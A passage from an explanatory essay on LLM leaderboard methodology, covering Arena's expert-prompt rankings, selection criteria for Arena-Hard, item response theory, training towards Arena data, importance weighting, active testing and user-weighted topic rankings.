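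Stretching can't account for all the shifts. GPT-4.5 lost 17 points on expert prompts and Grok 3 Mini gained 37, although GPT-4.5 ranks far higher on the general board. Stretching would also have widened Grok 4.1's 5-point lead over Opus 4.5, but Grok 4.1 trailed by 105 points on expert prompts.

Chance is a bigger concern in a category with so few prompts. Arena added Opus 4.5 to the leaderboard on 26 November 2025, five days before the date of the expert data. In early December, new models near the top of LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had between 8,000 and 14,000 votes and margins of ±7 or ±8 points. If 5.5% of those votes were on expert prompts, each model had about 440 to 770 expert votes. On a small category board later that month, LMArena gave a model with 425 votes a margin of ±31 points and one with 732 votes a margin of ±25.

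With margins of that size, the expert gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 would be about 105 points, give or take 40. Opus's expected win rate against Grok would be between 59% and 70%, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the lead may be exaggerated, though, because Opus had the largest gain of all 139 models, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Arena has since released the full history of its leaderboards by category and date, so anyone can check whether the gain shrank as more votes came in.

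Expert's ability to separate models is also limited because it has only 5.5% of the votes. Its margins of error are about four times as wide as the general board's, so the gaps between models would have to be about four times as large for it to separate as many pairs. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 is easily large enough, but Arena's analysis gives no separability figure for the other pairs.

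One way around small samples is to learn from all the votes at once. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict Bradley–Terry scores for any prompt. A ranking for a narrow topic can then use votes on similar prompts, but its accuracy depends on how well the trained model generalises from them.

### A general board that also changes

The general ranking, which serves as the baseline, has also changed. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena reports that these prompts are longer and harder than its usual ones and more often involve coding. The general ranking's mix of prompts has therefore become somewhat more like that of the selected rankings. Voters in these comparisons also favoured the answer on the left and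 models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry fit to correct for both.

By November 2026, Opus 4.5 also ranked above Grok 4.1 on the general board, at 54th to Grok's 69th. On software prompts, they ranked 45th and 87th. The software category includes easy prompts as well as hard ones, yet it shifts the rankings toward Opus as Expert did, so some of the expert gap may come from subject matter. Comparing expert and ordinary prompts within software would show how much of the gap remains when the topic is the same.

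## The view of quality built into a selected pool

Critics of automatic selection argue that a rule for picking prompts also determines what counts as a good model. Written criteria can favour some kinds of work over others, and statistical selection can favour whichever skill is most common in the pool. Developers may train their models for the prompts that the test favours, so the selection rule affects the models as well as their ranking.

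### What the seven criteria leave out

Li and colleagues report how many of the roughly 75,000 Arena prompts left after cleaning met each criterion, according to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Criterion | Share of prompts that meet it |
|---|---|
| Real-world application | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | 63.4% |
| Specificity | 57.3% |
| Technical accuracy | 39.0% |
| Complexity | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | 34.9% |
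| Creativity | 26.1% |

The average prompt met about 3.4 criteria, and only 17.9% met six or more. GPT-4-Turbo made the final selection using its own labels, but if it scored prompts similarly, a threshold of six would exclude about four fifths of the pool. Most of the excluded prompts aren't trivial, since 44% of the pool met three, four or five criteria and only 4.6% met none.

A prompt can miss one criterion and still qualify, so a coding request doesn't have to call for creativity. A request for a poem rarely calls for technical accuracy, so it would have to meet all six other criteria, including problem-solving and a completely unambiguous output.

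The published shares suggest that this matters in practice. If the criteria were unrelated, about 4% of prompts would meet six or more and 0.4% would meet all seven. The actual share meeting six or more was over four times as high, but the share meeting all seven was only half as high. Most of the criteria therefore tend to occur together, while at least one rarely occurs with the rest. Creativity is the most likely candidate, since it is the rarest criterion and the only one missing from the aeroplane problem described earlier.

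Li and colleagues acknowledge the technical tilt, describing the selected prompts as "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries" and listing a possible skew towards technical subjects among the method's limitations. The creative-writing prompts in version 2.0 partly address the complaint, but the prompts labelled "hard" are still all coding or mathematics.

### Who decides what to test

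Jung and colleagues object to the approach as well as the particular list, arguing that automatic selection of challenging prompts still relies on "predetermined notions of what makes a good evaluation". A small group of designers makes the choices for a much larger and more varied group of users. They make this point only briefly, in their review of earlier work, and they didn't test Arena-Hard itself. Their evidence is that Arena's rankings change with the topic.

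The argument depends on two claims. The first is that the order of the models changes with the mix of prompts, which is true of only some pairs of models. The second is that no fact about the models determines the right mix. This is hard to dispute, because a law firm and a game studio need different things, and more precise measurement wouldn't settle which of them the ranking should serve. Together, the claims show that no single ranking suits everyone, but not that rankings are arbitrary.

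An advantage of written criteria is that anyone can read them. A critic who wants more creative prompts can easily change the instructions and repeat the selection. Developers should also publish the shares of prompts that meet the criteria, because few people would guess from the list that only one prompt in 500 meets all seven.

A test can also be narrow on purpose. Someone choosing a model for difficult engineering work has good reason to ignore greetings and requests for love poems. The result is misleading only when readers take it as a measure of general quality.

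### Uniform sampling reflects whoever turns up

Even a uniform sample from Arena builds in a view of quality, because the pool depends on who uses the website and what they type. About 30% of the prompts are about programming and AI, which Jung and colleagues take as a sign that developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. Those users may want different things from a model than other people do.

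About 1,000 prompts in the same pool, less than 1%, are only greetings. Small talk is therefore a good reason to remove a few prompts, but a weak reason to remove four fifths of the pool.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes other ways in which Arena's pool differs from general use. Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many tasks involving long documents. People also resubmit their own prompts and submit ones that others have already used. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 197,217 single-turn conversations from late 2024 and early 2025 cut the total by about 20% on average. The paper also cites an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none mentioning Chaucer.

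The mix of prompts also changes over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian prompts went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A uniform sample from 2023 and one from 2025 would therefore test noticeably different things, without anyone having decided to change the test. Arena-Hard's English-only rule keeps the language fixed but leaves out a growing share of what users ask.

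Nobody wrote down the preferences behind a uniform sample, so they are harder to inspect than a list of criteria. Jung and colleagues had to sort the prompts into 400 clusters to find out what Arena's users were asking about. A selection rule could make the pool more balanced, for example by drawing equally from many subjects. BenchBuilder draws equally from its topic clusters, but only after its criteria have removed most of the less technical topics.

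### Discrimination assumes one order of merit

Item response theory needs no written list of qualities, because it selects prompts by how well they track the models' overall ability. But this assumes that the models have a single order of merit. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* that in the theory's two-parameter model, a language model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every question. The formula therefore cannot describe a question that generally weaker models are more likely to answer correctly.

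Suppose four models answer five coding prompts and two poetry prompts, scoring 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. A simple measure of a prompt's discrimination is the correlation between the models' scores on that prompt and their total scores on the other six.

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Coding 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
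| Coding 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Coding 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Coding 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Poetry 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Poetry 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.88 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |

Both poetry prompts have negative discrimination because the models that handle them well have low totals. If a program drops them, the totals become 5, 4, 2 and 0. The order is the same, but A now leads D by five prompts instead of three, and the test no longer shows that D is the best at poetry.

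If the pool had five poetry prompts and two coding prompts, and the pattern of results were reversed, D would come first and the program would drop the coding prompts. The statistic is higher for prompts that test whichever skill dominates the pool. Many programs allow only positive discrimination values, so they would give the minority prompts values near zero instead of negative ones. An adaptive test would then almost never pick those prompts.

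Land and Bikel used a similar filter when they looked for wrong answer keys. They set their ability scale using only questions whose results had a correlation above 0.2 with the models' accuracy on the rest of the same subset. That left 16,300 of 19,164 questions, so about 15% had no influence on which models counted as strong.

Their results are also the best defence of such filters. They flagged 874 questions on which success seemed to fall as ability rose. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. In one case, the supposedly better answer included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Dropping a question like that removes a mistake without excluding any reasonable view of quality.

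That still leaves about 166 flagged questions that appeared sound. Whether questions with no single best answer belong in the test is also a matter of judgment. Land and Bikel consider them poor test questions because a ranking treats every label as the truth. Their view is reasonable if the aim is one dependable ranking. Jung and colleagues, drawing on research into how people label data, argue that disagreement can be worth preserving. If some people prefer a short answer and others a detailed one, removing every such question makes the ranking more stable by leaving out something users care about.

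The statistics can't show whether a question is faulty or tests an unusual skill. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 72 models' answers to 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and finds that some questions do a poor job of separating strong models from weak ones, despite expert review. The paper lists ambiguity, a wrong answer key and irrelevant clues as possible causes, but a question may also test a skill that has too little weight in the total score. Someone has to read the question to find out which applies.

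The same paper looks for groups of MMLU-Pro questions on which models' results vary together. Four patterns stood out, which the paper tentatively interprets as multi-step quantitative problem-solving, recall of specialist facts, explanation of concepts, and judgment applied to cases. GPT-5 proposed the names. The patterns cut across subjects, so balancing a test by subject wouldn't necessarily balance these skills. But models that are good at one skill may also be good at the others, so four patterns don't imply four different rankings.

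### Equal scores from different strengths

Luo and colleagues give a clearer example of two models that a single scale describes badly. They studied 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One version of Microsoft's Phi-3 got 3,253 right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. These totals imply that Phi alone was right on 1,086 questions and DeepSeek alone on 1,072. A selection rule that favoured the questions only one model got right could make that model look far better than the other.

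Some of this disagreement would occur even if one scale were enough, because equally able models don't all fail on the same questions. If their errors were independent, these two would have disagreed on about half of the benchmark, compared with the 37% that Luo and colleagues observed. The differences between whole tasks are stronger evidence that one scale isn't enough, because they are too large for luck to plausibly explain. Phi got 92.0% right on questions about the order of adjectives and DeepSeek 56.0%. On geometric shapes, Phi got 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%.

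To describe such patterns, the researchers placed models and questions on a shared map:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall strength + question's easiness − distance between them

A model answers questions close to it on the map better than its overall strength would predict. In a test on 100 of the models, adding the distances improved predictions of held-out answers in all ten trials, even after accounting for differences between tasks and between correct answers. A single ranking therefore misses systematic differences in which questions each model answers well.

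The differences between models that a selected pool misses don't always reflect skill. Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench Hard task, has yes-or-no answers. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "yes" and all 128 wrong when it was "no". Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The data record only whether each answer was correct, but presumably BgGPT always answered "yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "no". Ignoring that kind of difference wouldn't be unfair to either model.

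*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a similar case in a test of basic deduction, where models had to work out which animal another animal feared. The questions fell into three groups that closely matched their correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf", which suggests that some models favoured particular animals whatever the question.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how much these answer patterns contributed to each model's score and ranked the models without that contribution. The median model moved 61 places. Phi fell from 396th to 814th, while DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. It isn't clear that the new ranking is better. In a separate experiment with 17 models, the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the answer options fell from 0.98 to 0.88 after a similar correction. Even if we accept that one scale is too simple, we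 still have to choose which differences should count.

### Discrimination changes with the language

If discrimination were a property of the question itself, a faithful translation should preserve it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* with about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, one of school mathematics in 11 languages and the other a version of MMLU in seven. The same models answered every translation, and the researchers fitted the item response model separately for each language.

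Difficulty carried over fairly well between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.5. For discrimination, which is how well a prompt separates strong models from weak ones, the average was only about 0.10 on both benchmarks. A prompt that discriminates well in English may therefore hardly do so in Swahili. Noise probably isn't the main explanation, because estimates from two halves of the models agreed strongly within one language.

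The effect on rankings was smaller than that correlation suggests. Dhar and colleagues selected the more informative half of the questions in one language, used them to rank models in another, and compared that ranking with the full benchmark's.

| Selection by | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, one-parameter model | 0.949 | 0.877 |
| Difficulty, two-parameter model | 0.960 | 0.795 |
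| Difficulty and discrimination | 0.962 | 0.777 |

These are median Spearman correlations for models left out of the fit. In mathematics, using discrimination did not make the rankings worse. On MMLU, the rankings were worse, but most of the drop came from the two-parameter model's difficulty estimates, and adding discrimination lowered the correlation by only another 0.018.

The one-parameter result on MMLU needs some caution because, within a single language, the same method gave a median correlation of 1.000 with about 33 questions per subject, which is surprisingly high for 103 models. All the models also had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for leading models. Even so, a developer who selects discriminative prompts in English and translates them has little reason to assume they will still be discriminative.

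### Training towards the pool

Once a test matters, developers have a reason to train for it. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on Arena, measured how much such training could help on Arena-Hard. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the data. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own examples of instructions, mathematics, code and tasks in several languages. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

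| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues didn't try to find the best settings, so they consider this a low estimate of what a determined developer could achieve. They conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't reflect broader improvement.

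The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and practice at conversation wouldn't necessarily help with those. A set of chat prompts from another source would have better tested whether the model had become more useful in general. Repeated prompts could also account for part of the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

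The experiment also doesn't show that selection makes a test easier to train for. The training data came from Arena as a whole, and the researchers didn't test the three copies on a random set of Arena prompts, where the win rate might have risen just as much.

Arena rejected the 112% figure as evidence about its leaderboard, arguing that Arena-Hard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena" because it uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. Arena is right that the experiment didn't measure human preferences. But the result is direct evidence about Arena-Hard itself, and the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports it as a gain on Arena-Hard.

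Arena's reply is in tension with its own researchers' promotion of Arena-Hard as a close match for human rankings, but both positions can be correct. The 98.6% correlation came from 20 models built before the benchmark existed. If developers train later models for the benchmark, those models' scores can rise faster than their standing with human voters, so the correlation may not hold for them.

In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo defends some of this training. Developers who train on the actual test questions are cheating, but it can be legitimate to improve a model by training it on the same kind of task. If the aim is to please users, training on their requests makes sense. The unfairness comes from unequal access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received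 29.7%. Dominguez-Olmedo proposes that Arena release all its data so that every developer can train on it.

That would make the contest fairer, but it would also give every developer the same reason to tailor its models to what Arena's users ask. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this and argues that the added pressure would force people to consider how much they care about the leaderboard. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a theoretical study of how leaderboards influence what developers invest in, cites a result by Donahue and Raghavan that ranking by ordinary win rate can push developers towards similar models. Weighting the wins differently can encourage them to specialise.

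## Correcting for selection by weighting

A test can over-sample some prompts and still estimate the ranking that uniform sampling would give. The tester records each prompt's probability of being selected, and a program then gives less weight to results on over-sampled prompts and more weight to results on under-sampled ones.

### Undoing a known selection

Let N be the number of prompts in the pool and π a prompt's chance of entering the test. Then:

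estimated pool average = (1/N) × sum of (result ÷ π) over the selected prompts

A prompt with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 prompts. Survey statisticians call this weighting method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1952. According to the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*, it becomes the ordinary average when every prompt has the same chance of selection.

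The importance weight of a prompt is its chance of being selected under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance of being selected. In the earlier example, 70% of the pool was everyday prompts and 30% technical, but the selected test was 20% everyday and 80% technical. The table shows the weights applied to 500 selected prompts.

| | Everyday | Technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 70 ÷ 20 = 3.5 | 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375 | |
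| Prompts in the test | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Model A's wins | 55 | 160 | 215 |
| Weighted wins | 192.5 | 60 | 252.5 |

Without weights, A wins 43% of the comparisons and loses to B. With weights, A wins 252.5 out of 500, or 50.5%, which is the uniform result.

A program can correct a whole leaderboard by multiplying each vote's contribution to the Bradley–Terry fit by the weight of its prompt. It can combine these weights with weights that make every pair of models count equally, which *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also applies to Arena's votes.

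### What the correction costs

In the corrected result, 100 everyday prompts carry 70% of the weight, so luck on those prompts matters a great deal. The effective sample size is the number of uniformly sampled prompts that would give the same precision. *Monte Carlo Integration and Variance Reduction*, a set of teaching notes, gives the usual approximation:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + variance of the weights)

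The variance of the weights here is 1.56, so the effective sample size is about 195, or 39% of the 500 prompts. The 95% interval around A's 50.5% is about 7 points either way, compared with 4.4 for a uniform sample of 500. B clearly won the uncorrected test, but the corrected result is too uncertain to show which model is better.

This formula uses only the weights, so it can never show a gain from over-sampling, but over-sampling does help when results vary more in one group than in another. The most precise estimate comes from giving each group a number of prompts proportional to its share of the pool times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, the standard deviations are about 0.49 and 0.50, so the best mix is almost exactly the original 70/30.

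Suppose instead that a model gets 98% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, and the hard ones are again 30% of the pool. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.5, and the most precise test is about 60% hard questions. With correct weights, 500 questions chosen this way estimate the model's score as precisely as about 1,115 chosen uniformly. The mix of 20% easy and 80% hard questions, which was wasteful in the earlier example, would match 900 uniform questions. Part of the gain comes from fixing the number of questions from each group in advance. Doing this with the original 70/30 mix would match about 770 uniform questions.

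The best prompts for estimating the pool average don't always look informative. Votes on greetings are close to coin flips, so they vary widely, and a precise estimate needs many of them. *Active Testing* (2021) draws a similar distinction between training and testing. A program choosing training examples benefits from ignoring noise that more data can't reduce, but a program estimating a score has to account for that noise because it affects the estimate. A tester who thinks votes on greetings are worthless should openly remove greetings from the target mix rather than under-sample them and then weight them back up.

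### Prompts that had no chance

Weighting works only if every prompt in the pool had some chance of being selected for the test. BenchBuilder's equal draw from each topic cluster meets this condition, because a prompt from a cluster of 800 has a small but known chance of selection. Its score threshold does not meet it, because prompts below the threshold have no chance of selection, and weighting can't replace their missing results.

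If the 70/30 pool had passed through a filter that kept only technical prompts, the tester would know that A wins 40% of those and nothing about the rest. A's overall win rate could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. Weighting Arena-Hard's results can therefore at best recover a ranking for prompts that pass its threshold, and most of what people ask does not pass it.

The usual safeguard is to draw a small part of the test uniformly. This removes the bias, but the estimate may be very imprecise. Suppose 95% of a test is technical prompts and 5% is a uniform draw from the whole pool. Of 500 prompts, only about 17 are everyday ones, each with a weight of 20, and the effective sample size is 35. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that this kind of sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. The variance can't be infinite in a finite pool where every prompt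 has some chance of being selected, but it can easily be large enough to make the test useless.

### When each choice depends on earlier results

Some programs choose each prompt based on the results so far. A prompt's overall chance of selection, π, then depends on answers that might have come out differently, so nobody can calculate it. But q, the chance that the program gave the prompt when it made the choice, is known.

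Active testing is a family of methods that work from q. They typically favour prompts on which the model seems likely to fail, so a plain average of the results makes the model look worse than it is. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, set out the standard correction, which dates from 2021 and has the name LURE. The m-th of M prompts gets the weight

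v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

The product (N − m + 1) × q is the probability of choosing the prompt divided by its probability under a uniform draw from the remaining prompts. If the product equals 1, the weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000, if the first prompt chosen was twice as likely to be chosen as each of the others, its weight is 0.55 if the test stops at 100 prompts and 0.75 if it continues to 500. The correction is smaller in the longer test because prompts that were less likely to be chosen at first had many later chances to be included.

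LURE's weighted average is unbiased under any selection rule that gives every remaining prompt some chance of being picked. Adaptive tests based on item response theory usually break this condition because they always pick the most informative prompt. Picking at random from the five most informative also breaks it. These tests depend on the fitted difficulties and discriminations being right, whereas LURE depends only on the recorded selection probabilities.

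Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also reduce the noise by using predictions of each result that take little compute. They subtract the part of the error that the predictions explain, which multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve the variance. Their experiments cover tabular and image data, not language models.

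### Savings on language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for large models. A helper model is given a few labelled examples and predicts the answers for the whole pool. Items are then more likely to be selected if the helper's predictions differ greatly from those of the model under test. A helper with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Over four text-classification datasets, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with uniform sampling, so the method needs about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy.

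The method failed when the 70-billion-parameter model helped select the items for its own test on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Wrong labels caused the failure. Of the 45 items the model got most badly wrong, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the worst 136 items solved the problem. A confident helper presumably gives such items a very low chance of selection, so the few that are selected have both a large error and a large weight.

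Weighting can save more when many earlier models have answered the same questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) used the results of 2,200 older models to test 2,200 newer ones. Their program predicts the new model's chance of success on every question. It mostly favours questions where that chance is near 50% or that quickly reveal the model's strengths, but selects a small share uniformly at random. The estimate is the average prediction plus a weighted correction from the real answers, similar to the corrected average that stayed most accurate on stronger models in the coreset studies. Poor predictions widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

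With complete past results, the effective sample size was four to five times that of uniform sampling. This may overstate the improvement, because the formula given for uniform sampling lets the number of questions vary by chance but divides by the planned number, which doubles the variance for a model that gets half the questions right. The comparison with the best competing method, where the effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times as large, is a safer measure of the improvement. On a benchmark with no past results of its own, where the program had to use results from another benchmark, the effective sample size was at most 1.32 times that of uniform sampling.

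Ordinary intervals don't account for testers who watch the results and stop once the interval is narrow enough. In a simulation in *CELEUS* (2026), the intervals from an earlier method that also adjusted its groups of questions during testing missed the true value 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *CELEUS* uses intervals that stay valid whenever the tester stops, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same aim.

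On MMLU, *CELEUS* needed 3,242 questions for an interval 5 points wide, while a method that sampled uniformly and had the same kind of guarantee needed 8,144. Across three datasets, *CELEUS* needed 54–62% fewer questions. Much of this reduction came from better statistics, since a simplified version of *CELEUS* that sampled uniformly and used no helper model needed only 5,110 questions on MMLU. The full version needed 18–37% fewer questions than the simplified one. When the researchers left out the weights, the estimates were off by 1 to 2 points, enough to reorder neighbouring models on many leaderboards.

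Being able to stop at any time takes more questions. A tester who fixes the number of questions in advance and calculates the interval once needs at most about 1,540 random questions for the same width, less than half of what *CELEUS* used on MMLU.

All of these methods estimate one model's score at a time, and Wu and colleagues treat ranking as a separate problem. When two models answer the same random questions, a correlation of 0.5 between their results halves the variance of the gap between them. A method that picks different questions for each model loses this reduction, so it would have to cut each model's variance by more than half to do better, and a 32% cut wouldn't be enough. For a ranking, it may be better to choose one weighted set for all the models and favour prompts where the gaps between the models' results vary most.

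### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

The same arithmetic works for mixes other than the uniform one. A company could weight votes to match its own requests, if it had enough votes on each kind of request. According to Frick and colleagues, a stable ranking for one topic takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Requests about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so Arena would have to collect at least half a million votes to rank models on them.

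Prompt-to-Leaderboard learns from all the votes together. Frick and colleagues built it from a small language model by replacing the last layer, which normally picks the next word, with one that gives a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict the winner from the prompt alone. To rank models for a chosen mix of prompts, the system predicts every pair's win rate on each prompt, averages each pair's rates across the mix, and fits one set of scores to the averages.

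On 41,507 votes kept out of training, it predicted winners much better than the general leaderboard did. The researchers also used it as a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, the best router scored 1389 on Arena, and the best single model available to it scored 1364, a lead that corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. This shows that different models are better on different prompts and that the system can often identify which. But a router needs only a good first choice, so the result is little evidence of how well the system ranks the other models.

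The researchers checked whole rankings for two categories, mathematics and Chinese. When averaged over 100 to 250 prompts, the predictions came close to the rankings from actual votes. Both categories are common on Arena, so the system had plenty of relevant training data. A rare topic would be a harder test, since the predictions are most useful there but there are few votes to check them against. The system also can't rank a new model until people have voted on it and the researchers have retrained the last layer.

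### Letting users set the weights

Jung and colleagues let users choose the mix of topics themselves. Their interface shows Arena's topics as a tree on one side and a ranking on the other. Users can select topics, leave out subtopics, double the weight of some topics and read the prompts behind any result. The ranking updates as they change the selection or weights.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, each choosing among ten models for a particular job. Several found that a broad topic contained material they didn't need. One, choosing a model for mathematics teaching, kept the school and early university topics and dropped the advanced ones. Another had expected Claude Opus to be best but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they had selected. Two used the double weighting. The study shows that people can use the tool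 to think through a choice, but it had no comparison group and didn't check whether the chosen models worked well afterwards.

Having too few votes is a serious problem at this level of detail. Dividing 135,634 votes among 400 fine topics leaves about 340 per topic, or 250 without ties. Each of the 53 models then has about nine decisive votes per topic. A model of average strength would win all nine about once in 500 tries, so luck alone would produce around 40 perfect records across all the models and topics. One participant saw a model with a 100% win rate in a mathematics topic and rightly dismissed it because of the tiny sample. Another added related topics to get more votes. Doubling a topic's weight instead gives the same few votes more influence.

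Prompt-to-Leaderboard's predictions can fill in for missing votes, but they come with no vote count to warn a careful user.

People who choose their own weights can also get the result they wanted. Any model that leads in one topic, as minimax-m1 did in mathematics, comes first if that topic gets all the weight. People can do this without intending to. The participant choosing a model for teaching noticed that Minimax was poor at comparing decimals and mentally gave that topic less weight, because students could "probably handle that on their own". That judgment may be sensible, but the participant made it after seeing the result, and it excused a weakness. Jung and colleagues warn that users' weights may reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases.

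A company can guard against this by setting the weights from a record of its own requests before it looks at any ranking. It can also publish how far the weights would have to move to change the leader. In the 70/30 example, the two models tie when one third of the prompts are technical, so a company that can't tell whether its own share is 30% or 35% has no basis for preferring either model.
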